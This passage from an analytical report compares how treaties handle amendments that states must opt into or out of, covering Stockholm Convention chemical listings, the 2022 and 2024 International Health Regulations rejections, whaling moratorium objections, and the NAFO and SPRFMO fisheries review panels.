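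| 2025 | From October 2026 | 0 by May 2026 | 0 by May 2026 |

Over the eight rounds up to 2023, the 18 opt-in parties had 144 chances to accept a round. They took 56, or 39 per cent, and 11 of those acceptances covered only some of the chemicals. The 168 opt-out parties had roughly 1,300 chances to refuse and used 12, about 1 per cent. They have since withdrawn all five of the refusals from 2009 to 2019. By this count, 161 of the opt-out parties are bound by every listing up to 2023, and South Korea is the only opt-in party bound by them all.

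These figures need a few corrections, none of which eliminates the gap. The record counts the EU as one party, but its member states are parties too, and the EU refuses listings on the basis of its own powers over chemicals. If each EU refusal also covers its member states, the refusal rate rises to about 5 per cent. Uzbekistan has accepted no amendments, but it joined only in 2019, and under the general law of treaties a late joiner normally becomes a party to the treaty as amended. Its declaration may change that. Russia joined after the 2009 amendments had taken effect but still accepted some of them separately.

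The empty row for 2025 is weak evidence about refusals, because governments tend to submit them late. United Nations (2025) lists the six parties that refused parts of the 2023 round: Ethiopia, the EU, Norway, Singapore, Thailand and the UK. Five of them sent their notices in the final week before the deadline. The one-year period for refusing the chlorpyrifos amendment ended on 9 October 2026, according to COLEAD's *Chlorpyrifos addition to the Stockholm Convention*. The UN sent a second notice of 2025 amendments on 16 December 2025, so the deadline for those is still a few days away.

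Refusals have become more common, with four in the first five rounds and eight in the next three. All six refusals in 2023 included UV-328, an industrial chemical. The early rounds may have dealt mostly with chemicals that few countries still needed, which would have given them little reason to opt out. Before it joined, Australia had stopped making, importing or using nine of the ten intentionally produced chemicals on the original list.

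### Australia, India and China

Australia has accepted none of the chemicals added since 2004, according to the United Nations record. It chose opt-in deliberately, and the 2003 analysis explains that each new chemical would go through Australia's full domestic treaty process, including a parliamentary committee hearing and a regulatory impact study. *Stockholm Convention*, from Australia's Department of Agriculture, confirms that this is still the rule.

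Australia wants to be able to comply with a listing before it accepts it, so not accepting one doesn't necessarily mean Australia opposes it. The Australian Government gives this as the reason it had not ratified the listings of PFOS and PFOA, two long-lasting fluorinated chemicals, and describes work on a national standard that would make compliance possible. In July 2025, 16 years after the convention listed PFOS, Australia banned the import, export and manufacture of both chemicals and a third, PFHxS, according to the NSW Environment Protection Authority's *THREE PFAS CHEMICALS BANNED THIS WEEK* (2025). A missing acceptance in the UN's record therefore doesn't reliably show what a country allows at home, though it does mean that other parties have no treaty obligation to cite.

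Australia has also tacitly accepted one addition to the treaty. Declarations under Article 25(4) cover only the three chemical annexes, so the ordinary opt-out rule applied when the Conference added Annex G, on arbitration and conciliation. Parliament was still informed, as the Australian Government told it that the government welcomed the new annex and did not intend to refuse it. But Annex G banned nothing, and Australia might well have ratified it promptly under the opt-in rule.

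India accepted nothing for almost 15 years, then accepted eight decisions on 18 December 2020: five of the nine from 2009, the only one from 2013, and one each from 2015 and 2017. It has accepted none from 2011 or from any round since 2017. The government appears to be choosing which chemicals it can give up.

China has accepted whole rounds of amendments, but late. It ratified the 2009 and 2011 rounds together in December 2013, the 2013 round in September 2016, and the 2015 and 2017 rounds in March 2023. The 2015 listings took effect for China six and a half years after they bound the opt-out parties, and China has not accepted any amendments adopted after 2017.

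### Why this is not a clean experiment

States chose their own default, so the gap between 99 per cent and 39 per cent does not measure the default's effect. A government that expected to dislike future listings, or whose constitution required a parliamentary vote on each one, had good reason to choose opt-in and would probably have refused more listings than average under any rule. Bahrain's declaration refers to its constitutional rules. The opt-in group also includes China, India and Russia, which have large chemical industries to protect.

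The pattern of acceptances gives some idea of how much of the gap comes from real objections. A state that objects to particular chemicals should accept some and leave out others, as India, Russia and Canada have done. Those three account for nine of the 11 partial acceptances. Accepting everything in batches suggests delay instead. Bangladesh accepted all six rounds from 2009 to 2019 on a single day in November 2022, and Argentina accepted four rounds on one day two months later. Bangladesh probably had not objected to all of those listings. It may have needed the time to prepare, but an opt-out party that needs time has to say so in writing, and few have.

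South Korea is the best evidence that opt-in causes delay even when a party has no lasting objection. It has accepted all eight rounds up to 2023, the last on 29 April 2026, according to the United Nations' *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2026). But each round took effect there six months to three years later than it did for the opt-out parties.

New Zealand is a useful comparison with Australia because it is under the opt-out rule. It refused both the 2009 and the 2013 rounds, telling the UN it was "currently unable to accept" them, but withdrew both refusals in December 2016 and has refused nothing since. New Zealand could therefore stay out when it wanted to, for six years in one case, yet every listing up to 2023 now binds it, while none binds Australia. This is only one pair of countries, and they differ in many other ways.

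Three states switched from opt-in to opt-out, which allows a comparison of the same government under each rule. Under opt-in, Spain accepted the 2009 round about a year after it had taken effect elsewhere, and Slovakia and Estonia took around three years. None has refused a listing in its own name since switching. But these states were again self-selected, as they were the most comfortable with giving up the declaration, and all three are EU members that follow EU chemicals law anyway.

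### Galbraith's comparison across treaties

A better test would compare states that did not choose their own default. *Treaty Options* (Galbraith 2013) comes closer to this by examining clauses that let states vary how far they commit to a treaty, including clauses on whether the International Court of Justice can decide disputes. Some treaties give the court jurisdiction over a party only if it opts in, while others give it jurisdiction unless the party opts out. A state can accept or refuse the court's jurisdiction under either kind of clause, so the wording should make little difference if governments simply weigh the advantages and disadvantages.

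Hyvarinen reports in *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations* that only a small percentage of states accepted the court's jurisdiction under opt-in clauses, while 80 per cent accepted it under opt-out clauses. Under the UN climate convention, an opt-in treaty, only the Netherlands accepted it.

The Stockholm Convention also has an opt-in clause of this kind, and the results fit the same pattern. Only seven of the 186 parties, about 4 per cent, have declared that they accept the court's jurisdiction. Australia's 2003 analysis said that Australia would accept both the court and arbitration, but the UN's record contains no such declaration. The government may have changed its mind or neglected to file one. Under an opt-out clause, the same inaction would have counted as acceptance.

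In Galbraith's comparison the drafters set the default, which removes the main problem with the Stockholm figures but creates another, because drafters don't choose at random either. They may write opt-out clauses into treaties where they already expect most states to accept the court, and states that distrust the court may not join those treaties at all. Both effects would raise the 80 per cent figure. Still, the gap is so large that they would have to be enormous to account for all of it.

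Galbraith explains the result with behavioural economics, which has found that people tend to stick with the default option. Whether governments do the same is less certain. *Behavioral International Law and Economics* (2014) calls applying findings about individuals to bodies such as states the most important problem for this kind of research, since officials' errors might cancel out or add up when a government deliberates. The default could also matter without any bias. Ratifying takes staff, legal work and often parliamentary time, so a busy government can sensibly put it off for a chemical it hardly uses.

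Effort can't be the whole explanation either. Hyvarinen reports that states usually join optional protocols to human rights treaties at much higher rates than they use opt-in clauses in the main treaties. Joining a protocol, which is a separate agreement, is hardly less work than making a declaration under an opt-in clause. Perhaps a separate agreement gets more attention from campaigners and ministers, while an optional clause is easy to forget.

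Accepting a court's jurisdiction also differs from banning a chemical. It usually has no consequences until someone brings a case, so governments may leave the default in place. A listing can close a factory, and the affected industry will make sure its government notices. That suggests the default has less influence when a listing would cause economic harm. On the other hand, a state considers a court clause once, while reading the whole treaty, but new listings keep arriving for decades, each with its own deadline, so governments have more chances to overlook one.

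Galbraith's study and the Stockholm record together make it very likely that the default has a real effect. The evidence is strongest on timing, because South Korea, China and Bangladesh all accepted whole rounds of amendments that would have applied to them years earlier if silence had counted as acceptance. The evidence is weaker on whether states end up bound at all. The 60-point gap between the two Stockholm groups almost certainly overstates the default's effect on that outcome, and neither source shows by how much.

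## The International Health Regulations: states that reject amendments

Under the International Health Regulations, which set out how states detect, report and respond to outbreaks that could cross borders, a state that stays silent about an amendment accepts it. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) cannot opt out of this rule in advance, whereas a state joining the Stockholm Convention can decide that its silence will never bind it to a new listing. In 2025 seven governments therefore rejected amendments so that their parliaments or other domestic bodies could approve them later. Four others, including the United States, rejected the same amendments without promising to reconsider them.

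### Articles 21 and 22

WHO's constitution gives the World Health Assembly, where every member has a vote, two ways to make binding rules. It can adopt agreements by a two-thirds majority, but these bind only the states that accept them. Under Article 21, it can also adopt regulations on a short list of subjects by a simple majority. These subjects include quarantine, the naming of diseases, diagnostic standards, and the quality and labelling of medicines.

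Under Article 22, regulations come into force for all members after due notice, except those that reject them or enter a reservation within the period stated in the notice. A regulation still binds the rest, no matter how many members reject it. In *New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, Munoz Tellez (2025) contrasts this opt-out procedure with the ratification needed for the 2025 Pandemic Agreement.

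The Assembly first used this power to control epidemics in 1951 and rewrote the rules in 2005, after the SARS outbreak. Any party or WHO's Director-General can propose an amendment to the 2005 Regulations. The Director-General circulates the text at least four months before the Assembly considers it. If the Assembly adopts the amendment, the Director-General notifies all parties, and the time limits run from that notice. The World Health Assembly's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2022) shortened two of these limits.

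| Time limit for an amendment | Before the 2022 change | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection or reservation | 18 months from notice | 10 months from notice |
| Entry into force | 24 months from notice | 12 months from notice |
| Extra time to adjust domestic law | Up to 12 months | Up to 12 months |

A late rejection has no effect. A state that needs extra time to make adjustments must declare before the rejection deadline which ones it still has to make.

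Rejecting a whole amendment is simpler than rejecting part of one. A full rejection needs no reasons, and other states can't challenge it. A partial rejection counts as a reservation, which must be compatible with the object and purpose of the Regulations. If a third of the other parties object within three months and the state doesn't withdraw the reservation, the Assembly can refuse it by majority vote. Even then, the amendment doesn't enter into force for that state until it withdraws the reservation.

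The opt-out procedure covers the whole text of the Regulations, including the clause that contains the time limits, while SOLAS and the Chemical Weapons Convention confine their easier amendment procedures to annexes. In 1994, SOLAS governments doubted that they could shorten their own timetable by tacit acceptance, but the Health Assembly shortened the Regulations' time limits this way in 2022.

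### 2022: four states reject a shorter deadline

The 2005 text had been amended only once before, in 2014, when the Assembly made yellow fever vaccination certificates valid for life. This minor change took effect for every party two years later.

In January 2022 the United States proposed a broad package of amendments to fix weaknesses that the COVID-19 pandemic had exposed. Governments could agree only on the part about timing. Fletcher (2022) reported in *Assembly Approves Process to Update International Health Regulations on Pandemic Response* that the Assembly halved the two-year period for amendments.

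The old time limits still applied to these amendments. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reproduces the Director-General's notice of 31 May 2022, which gave parties until 1 December 2023 to reject the amendments and set entry into force for 31 May 2024.

Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected the 2022 amendments, which shortened the period for rejecting future amendments from 18 months to 10. Iran gave no reason. The Dutch government expected to miss the deadline for completing its constitutional procedures, and New Zealand wanted more time to consider the amendments. Only Slovakia objected to the shorter period itself. Governments were then negotiating much larger amendments, and Slovakia did not want less time to examine them. It feared that some of the proposals would conflict with its constitution and the "legal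 guarantees of its sovereignty".

### 2024: eleven rejections

Those larger negotiations began with more than 300 proposals and nearly collapsed. The Assembly adopted a much smaller set by consensus on 1 June 2024, the last day of its session. The amendments add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", above the existing public health emergency of international concern. They require each state to have a national authority to carry out the Regulations, and give WHO a larger role in improving access to vaccines and other health products. They also create a committee of states to support implementation and a mechanism to coordinate funding, but not the new fund that developing countries had wanted.

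Although the amendments were adopted by consensus, some states did not commit to accepting them. Third World Network, an advocacy group, reports that Slovakia dissociated itself from the amendments after their adoption and that Russia stressed the right to reject them. The UK had an election coming and the Netherlands had a caretaker government, so both left the decision to their next governments.

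The Director-General sent the notice on 19 September 2024, after staff had aligned the text in six languages. Parties had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments, which took effect on 19 September 2025. Eleven states rejected them.

| State | Date in 2025 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 21 February | Parliamentary approval pending |
| Israel | 4 July | "Current circumstances" |
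| Canada | 8 July | Domestic treaty process unfinished |
| Czech Republic | 14 July | Constitutional requirements not yet met |
| Germany | 14 July | Legislation unfinished |
| Philippines | 15 July | Domestic legal requirements |
| Austria | 17 July | Parliamentary approval pending |
| Argentina | 18 July | Review of legal, institutional and budgetary implications |
| Italy | 18 July | None |
| United States | 18 July | Sovereignty and civil liberties |
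| Brazil | 19 July | Approval by Congress pending |

As with the Stockholm Convention, most refusals came just before the deadline. WHO also received reservations to the amendments, and other parties then had time to challenge those reservations.

The eleven states make up less than 6 per cent of the parties, but they include some of the world's largest economies. Five of them are members of the European Union. On 26 May 2025, less than two months before the deadline, the Council of the European Union had adopted a decision inviting member states to accept the amendments.

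### Rejecting first and approving later

The seven states that cited domestic procedures made what could be called precautionary rejections. Germany's constitution, for example, requires legislation before the amendments can bind the country, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*. The cabinet adopted the bill only on 16 July 2025, three days before the deadline, according to the ministry's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. If Germany had stayed silent, it would have been bound internationally before its parliament had voted. It told WHO that it greatly regretted not being able to finish in time and promised to withdraw its rejection once the law was in place. The Bundestag later passed the bill, which also needed the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German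 states.

A state can withdraw a rejection at any time. The amendment then binds it as soon as the Director-General receives the withdrawal, but no earlier than 12 months after the original notice of the amendment. A precautionary rejection therefore turns the opt-out rule into an opt-in rule for that state, much like Australia's declaration under the Stockholm Convention, except that the state must repeat the rejection for each amendment.

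The extra 12 months for adjusting domestic law would not have solved Germany's problem, because a state that uses them is already bound by the amendment and is only asking for time to comply. The extension suits a government that has the authority to accept an amendment but still has laws to rewrite, while one that can't accept without parliament has to reject the amendment. France, Ireland, South Africa and at least five other states asked for the extension in 2025.

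Canada's record suggests that the shorter deadline contributed to these rejections. Canada did not reject the 2022 amendments, and the Canada Treaty Series dates its formal acceptance to 24 May 2024, a week before they took effect. The deadline for rejection had passed almost six months earlier, so the acceptance probably made no difference to whether Canada was bound. But the two-year period had allowed Canada to finish its domestic process before the amendments took effect. In 2025, with half the time and a much longer text, Canada expected not to finish the process before the new amendments took effect, and it rejected them.

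The old 18-month period would probably have prevented some of the seven rejections, but not all. The Netherlands still had 18 months, until March 2026, to reject the 2024 amendments because it had rejected the 2022 ones. It rejected them more than a year early because it already knew that 18 months would be too short. Eight more months might have been enough for Germany, whose bill was ready in July 2025.

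Precautionary rejections can also last a long time. The Netherlands promised in August 2023 to withdraw its rejection of the 2022 amendments once it had met its constitutional requirements, but eighteen months later it was still applying the old articles. After a rejection, parliament faces no further deadline, and the rejection has few consequences for the state. A state that rejects a health amendment stays under the old text, whereas a shipowner whose government objects to a SOLAS amendment may have trouble in foreign ports.

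### The sovereignty objection

The United States announced its rejection one day before the deadline. The US health department claimed in a press release (HHS 2025) that the amended Regulations would let WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions in response to "potential public health risks". It added that they would bind the United States unless it rejected them by 19 July, even though it was leaving WHO. *Trump pulls US from World Health pandemic reforms* (The Standard) quotes Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio as warning of "unwarranted interference with our national sovereign right to make health policy". Kennedy also said that the amendments invited "narrative management, propaganda, and censorship" (The Hill, *US rejects amendments to WHO international health regulations*).

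The claim about lockdowns is wrong. The German Federal Ministry of Health points out that WHO's recommendations remain non-binding, and Munoz Tellez writes that the amendments give WHO no new powers. The censorship complaint has slightly more basis, because the amended list of capacities that states must develop includes addressing misinformation. But the Regulations let each government decide how to do that, and the United States could have entered a reservation on that point.

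Opponents also object to the procedure. *U.S. Rejects International Health Regulations Championed by Biden, With Italy and Israel*, by the conservative campaign group C-Fam, reports Kennedy's concern about ceding sovereignty to the UN bureaucracy. On this view, a country should not acquire new obligations just because its government did not send a rejection, especially obligations to an organisation it has decided to leave.

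The sovereignty objection fails as an argument that WHO can impose rules on an unwilling government, because the opt-out lets a government refuse amendments. The United States rejected the amendments by letter and is not bound by them. It did not have to persuade other governments, win a vote or leave the Regulations. Slovakia, a small state, used the same procedure in 2023.

The reply is weaker if the concern is about parliaments, because a government can bind its country by doing nothing, and the legislature may never vote. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, UK officials reviewed the amendments for ten months, and the government then deliberately let all of them take effect. The German and Brazilian rejections show that a country can require its parliament's approval. The remedy is in national constitutions, and the Regulations leave room for it, though ten months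 is a short time for a parliament to act.

The length of the objection period also affects which government decides. The Biden administration joined the consensus in June 2024, and the Trump administration took office in January 2025 with six months left to reject. If the Regulations had used the 90-day objection period of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the deadline would have been 18 December 2024, and silence would have bound the United States a month before the change of government. Critics of tacit acceptance could fairly object that a short period makes it easier for an outgoing government to commit its successor.

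### Several versions at once

When the 2024 amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, the 196 parties at the time were working from three versions of the Regulations.

| Amendments in force | States |
|---|---|
| Neither the 2022 nor the 2024 amendments | Iran, Netherlands, New Zealand, Slovakia |
| The 2022 amendments only | Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, Philippines, United States |
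| Both | The other 182, apart from any with reservations still pending |

Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, like the Netherlands, had kept the longer time limits by rejecting the shorter ones. They had until 19 March 2026 to reject the 2024 amendments, and any that did not reject them became bound on 19 September 2026. Such a state is bound by the 2024 amendments but not the 2022 ones, which creates a fourth version of the Regulations. Most parties had until 8 November 2025 to object to other states' reservations, but those under the old rules had until 8 February 2026.

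The practical damage is probably modest so far. All parties still have the core duties of the 2005 text, including reporting serious outbreaks to WHO. The states that rejected the amendments have not accepted the pandemic emergency as a level of alert. But it is a type of public health emergency of international concern, which they do recognise, so the older rules should still apply to them if the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency.

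The new institutions are a bigger problem. The 2024 amendments created a committee open to "all States Parties", and it is unclear whether that includes states that have rejected the amendment creating it. The committee first met in Geneva from 31 August to 2 September 2026. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), in *WHO*, report that its agenda included its own terms of reference and those of the new funding mechanism. The meeting ended 17 days before the amendments could bind Iran, New Zealand or Slovakia. A state that rejects amendments provisionally, while its parliament considers them, may therefore miss the decisions on how the amendments will work.

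### Did the deadline make the amendments public?

The number of rejections rose from none for the 2014 amendment to four for the 2022 amendments and eleven for those of 2024. This increase alone is not enough to conclude that the deadline turned a procedure designed for quiet technical changes into a public test of sovereignty.

The yellow fever amendment is evidence against this, because it also had a deadline and no state rejected it. Between that amendment and the later ones, the pandemic made WHO controversial and led governments to propose high-profile amendments on money, medicines and compliance that went beyond technical changes. Slovakia rejected the 2022 amendments, which were technical, largely because of what it expected to come next.

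The deadline affected how governments expressed their opposition. If the 2024 amendments had needed ratification, the Trump administration could have ignored them, as governments do with many treaties. Under Article 22 it had to reject them in writing by a fixed date, and it publicized the rejection with a joint statement by two cabinet members and a video. The deadline also forced Germany, Canada and Brazil, which did not oppose the amendments, to put formal rejections on record alongside the American one. Most other governments sent WHO nothing before the deadline.

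## Whaling and fisheries: objections by the states a rule is aimed at

In whaling and deep-sea fishing, objections usually come from the few states whose fleets a new limit would restrict. A handful of opt-outs can therefore exempt much of the catch, while the limit still binds dozens of parties that have no fleet. By contrast, most of the governments that rejected the 2024 health amendments were waiting for their parliaments.

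### Article V: one objection gives everyone more time

The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) created the International Whaling Commission, in which each member government has one vote. The convention's Schedule, which works like an annex, contains the catch limits, seasons and protected species. Under Article V, three quarters of the members voting can amend the Schedule, and the change takes effect 90 days after the Commission notifies governments. Amendments adopted in September 2018 took effect on 29 December, according to the Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018).

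If any government objects within the 90 days, the amendment is delayed for all governments by another 90 days, during which any other government may object. Governments also get at least 30 days to respond to the last objection received in the second period, so the latest deadline is about 210 days after notification. The amendment then binds every government that has not objected. An objector doesn't have to give reasons and stays exempt until it withdraws its objection.

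Australia used the rule in 1951 to object to a paragraph on sperm whales, which delayed that paragraph for all members until 20 February 1952. A notice to governments, *Amendments To The Schedule To The Above-Mentioned Convention*, reports that the other amendments in the batch took effect on 18 November 1951.

The extra time matters because whaling fleets compete for the same animals. Article V prevents the Commission from giving quotas to particular factory ships or groups of them, so it can only set a total for all the fleets to share. If one government opts out of a lower total, its fleet can take the whales that the others leave. A government may therefore accept a limit only if its rivals do, and the extension lets it find out before it commits. The Stockholm Convention has no such extension, so a party that refuses at the last minute leaves the others almost no time to react.

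The drawback is that one objection can easily lead to others, until the limit no longer covers most of the whalers. The convention's rule on withdrawal is similar. When one member gives notice of withdrawal, the others have a month to give notice too and leave on the same day.

### The 1982 moratorium

In July 1982 the Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. The vote was 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions. Because the change needed three quarters of the votes, it would have failed if two of its supporters had voted against it. Raising the limits takes the same majority, so a minority can now keep them at zero.

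Of the moratorium's seven opponents, Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in time. Brazil, Iceland and South Korea did not, so the moratorium bound them.

| State | Response in 1982 | What it did later |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | Objected | Withdrew its objection in 1983 |
| Soviet Union | Objected | Stopped commercial whaling in 1987, but Russia has kept the objection |
| Norway | Objected | Stopped commercial whaling after 1987, then resumed in 1993 under its objection |
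| Japan | Objected | Withdrew its objection by 1988, hunted under research permits, and left the Commission in 2019 |
| Iceland | Did not object | Left in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation |

Norway's case shows why a state might keep an objection it isn't using. In 1992 the Commission's scientists suggested that minke whales in the North Atlantic and Antarctic were numerous enough to sustain some whaling, but the Commission refused to set a quota, according to EBSCO's *Norway Resumes Whaling in Defiance of International Ban*. Norway resumed commercial whaling the following year, which its objection made legal. The Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, says Norwegian whalers had killed more than 11,800 minke whales by the mid-2010s, and complains that Norway has abandoned the Commission's scientific requirements for setting quotas. Article V provides no remedy, because an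 objector can set its own limit or none at all.

Japan withdrew its objection under pressure from the United States, which could cut Japan's fishing quotas in American waters under US law. Those quotas were worth more to Japan than whaling. The deadline for objecting had long passed, so Japan could not object again. It turned instead to Article VIII, which lets any government permit its nationals to kill whales for research, in whatever numbers it chooses. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as research under that article. Japan left the Commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

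Iceland had missed its chance to object to the moratorium, so it left the convention and rejoined with a reservation. In the reservation, reproduced in the Dutch treaty database Overheid.nl, Iceland promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006. Sweden objected to the reservation, but Iceland stayed a member and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. An opt-out deadline therefore does little to constrain a state that can leave and rejoin with a reservation.

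Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 whales by all these routes between 1986 and August 2024, according to EIA (2024), another campaign group. Statista reports 1,213 whales killed worldwide in 2023. Of these, 550 were caught under objections or reservations or in breach of the rules, non-members caught 294, and indigenous and other subsistence hunters took the remaining 369. Roughly 70 per cent of the kill was therefore commercial whaling that the moratorium did not prevent.

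Still, the total was about 6,700 in the mid-1980s, and catches have since fallen even in states that the moratorium did not bind. The Soviet Union stopped whaling without withdrawing its objection, and Japan withdrew its own because of a threat from outside the treaty. The objections preserved a legal right to hunt, but trade pressure and falling demand for whale meat probably had more effect on how many whales were killed.

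Whaling states have a reasonable argument for the right to object. Article V requires amendments to rest on scientific findings and to take the whaling industry's interests into account, and in 1992 a majority with no whaling industry overruled the Commission's scientists. Without an opt-out, Norway would have had to comply or leave the Convention. But nobody reviews objections, so a government with scientific support has the same right to object as one that simply wants to kill more whales.

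### The Northwest Atlantic: quotas that members set for themselves

The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) has managed most fish stocks beyond Canada's 200-mile zone since 1979. Its members could also object to a quota and then set their own. The European Community did this repeatedly, according to Ritimo, especially after Spain joined in 1986. Spain had a large long-distance fleet but few fishing rights in Community waters, and many other countries had closed their coastal waters to it. Many of its boats went to the waters off Canada instead.

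The worst dispute was over Greenland halibut, also called turbot. NAFO set a limit of 27,000 tonnes for 1995, less than half the previous year's total. The European Union's representative opened the meeting on dividing it by expressing hope for an agreement on shares, according to NAFO's record. NAFO gave Canada about 60 per cent, or 16,300 tonnes, and the EU 3,400 tonnes. The EU objected and gave its own fleet 18,630 tonnes, according to ICSF's *The turbot war*. Together, the Canadian and EU quotas exceeded the limit by 29 per cent, not counting any catch by Russia or Japan.

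Canada responded by declaring the whole fishing ground closed, which the EU did not accept. On 9 March 1995 Canadian patrol boats chased the Spanish trawler Estai in international waters, fired on it and seized it. Its net had undersized mesh and an illegal inner liner, according to a Canadian fishers' union leader writing for ICSF, a group that supports fishworkers. Revel, in a thesis on the dispute, considers the seizure illegal under international law.

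In the settlement that followed, the European Community and Canada reaffirmed the 27,000-tonne limit and agreed to put observers on their fishing vessels. Down To Earth's *Canada and the European Union silence their cannons* reports that they also took equal shares of 41 per cent each. Each share was about 11,070 tonnes, more than three times what NAFO had given the EU. Canada, which had won under NAFO's procedure, received about 5,200 tonnes less than NAFO had given it.

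The objection alone might not have won the EU such a good settlement, which also followed an armed seizure that put Canada in an awkward legal position. But a government watching the dispute could reasonably have concluded that objecting was worthwhile. NAFO members agreed in 2007 to let panels review objections, but this reform amended the treaty itself and needed ratification, so it took effect only in 2017.

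### The South Pacific: objections with conditions

The South Pacific fisheries convention, in force since August 2012, provided for review panels from the start. It created the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO), whose commission tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, it can adopt a measure by three quarters of the votes cast. The measure binds all members 90 days after notification.

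Under the SPRFMO convention, a member has 60 days to object to a decision, and may do so only on the grounds that the decision unjustifiably discriminates against it or conflicts with the convention or the international law of the sea. The member must also adopt an alternative measure that is "equivalent in effect" to the decision and starts on the same date.

A review panel must be in place within 30 days of the end of the objection period. The objector picks one member, the commission's chair picks another, and together they choose a third, who can't be a national of the objecting state. The panel has 45 days to decide whether the objection is justified and whether the alternative is equivalent. The objector normally pays 70 per cent of the cost.

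If the objection fails, the state has 45 days to comply or start formal dispute proceedings. If the panel finds discrimination but considers the alternative inadequate, it recommends a different one, and the state has 60 days to adopt it or start dispute proceedings. If the decision itself breaks the law, the commission must meet again to reconsider it. Members can't object to temporary emergency measures.

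### Three panels on one fish

SPRFMO's *Article 17* lists three objections so far, from Russia in 2013, Ecuador in 2018 and Russia again in 2023. All three concerned shares of the catch of jack mackerel, which lives on the high seas and in the coastal waters of Chile, Peru and Ecuador.

The 2013 case arose after the stock had fallen, by 2010, to an estimated 11 per cent of its unfished size. The new commission set a limit of 360,000 tonnes and divided it according to members' catches in 2010. Russia had reported 41,315 tonnes for that year, all from one ship, the Lafayette. French inspectors had found no fishing gear on board, and Peruvian vessels had transferred 31,275 tonnes of fish to the ship. The commission disregarded the Russian figure, which left Russia with no quota. Russia objected and set itself a limit of 19,944 tonnes.

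The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2013) found that giving Russia no quota was unjustifiable discrimination, because Russia had a long history in the fishery. But the panel also rejected Russia's own limit, which could have taken fish from other members' quotas. It recommended that Russia fish only once the other members were unlikely to catch the full 360,000 tonnes, and stop when the total catch reached that figure. Russia agreed a month later, according to SPRFMO's *Russian Federation accepts Recommendations* (2013). The reported catch for the year was 353,123 tonnes, and in 2014 the commission gave Russia a quota of 13,445 tonnes.

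In 2018 the panel rejected Ecuador's objection. It found no discrimination and no breach of the convention, and did not accept Ecuador's alternative as equivalent. Ecuador's share rose from 0.24 to 1.26 per cent in 2020, but only after Ecuador agreed to apply the commission's measure in its own waters.

The 2023 dispute was over how to divide a larger catch limit. The stock had recovered, and the commission raised the limit by 20 per cent. It also gave Chile a larger share and three newcomers 1,100 tonnes each, so it cut every other member's percentage by about 8 per cent. The measure passed by 13 votes to 3, with China, Peru and Russia against. Russia's quota still rose from 29,543 to 32,649 tonnes, but Russia wanted the full 20 per cent increase, so it objected and set itself a limit of 35,452 tonnes. China also objected, but withdrew its objection before the hearing.

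The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2023) rejects Russia's claim that the commission needed its consent to reduce its share. However, the panel did find discrimination in the procedure. Members had spent only five days negotiating percentages meant to last ten years. Three of the six members that caught significant amounts of jack mackerel had voted against. The other ten voting members, which had no quota or passed theirs on to others, all voted in favour. The panel recommended a limit of 33,974 tonnes for Russia, which would give it slightly less than half of the extra amount it wanted.

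### Does the repair work?

| Objection | Quota set by the organisation | Objector's own quota | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 1995 | 3,400 tonnes | 18,630 tonnes | About 11,070 tonnes, after an armed seizure |
| Russia, 2013 | None | 19,944 tonnes | Whatever the others left below the total limit |
| Ecuador, 2018 | 0.24 per cent of the limit | A larger share | Objection fails |
| Russia, 2023 | 32,649 tonnes | 35,452 tonnes | 33,974 tonnes recommended |

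The review panel procedure seems to work well for the kind of dispute it has handled. In 1995 the EU gave itself an extra 15,230 tonnes, or 56 per cent of the total limit, whereas the 2023 panel recommended an extra 1,325 tonnes for Russia, about 0.13 per cent of the limit. In both Russian cases, the panel issued its findings exactly 45 days after it was formed, soon enough to affect that year's fishing. Russia still fishes under the commission's quotas, and VNIRO (2026), a Russian state research institute, reports that Russia's quota rose by 7.9 per cent this year.

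States can still gain by objecting, though much less than they could in 1995. Russia won something both times, and in 2023 the panel allowed it more than the commission had, partly because Russia usually doesn't catch its full quota. That's a rather generous reading of "equivalent in effect". If several members had objected and received the same 15 per cent increase, the total could have exceeded the limit.

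The three cases were also fairly easy, because they concerned shares of a total that the objectors said they accepted, and the stock has been growing since 2013. No panel has yet heard an objection from a major fishing state that rejects the total itself. If such a state lost before the panel, it could start dispute proceedings, and the decision would not bind it while those continued.

The procedure also does not affect catches outside the commission's jurisdiction. Peru has not agreed to apply the jack mackerel measures in its own waters. In 2022 the total catch of the stock exceeded the recommended limit by 6.6 per cent, or about 59,000 tonnes, and some members blamed Peru for this fourth such excess in a row. The excess was far larger than the tonnage Russia and the commission disputed the following year.

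Whaling would have been a much harder test of the South Pacific convention's rules. Norway could have argued that the moratorium conflicted with the requirement for scientific findings, and it might have won. But the commission could then have confirmed its decision, leaving Norway to comply or start dispute proceedings. Norway would also have needed an alternative equivalent to a total catch of zero, which would probably have ruled out any whaling. The convention allows no reservations, so Iceland could not have relied on one. Its commission sets the procedures for research fishing, so a member can't simply issue its own permits as Japan did. Any member can still leave with a year's notice.

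## The Montreal Protocol: adjusted limits that bind every party

Once the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopt a new limit on an ozone-depleting chemical, it binds all of them, including any that voted against it. A party cannot opt out by objecting, whereas Norway objected to the whaling moratorium and kept its right to hunt.

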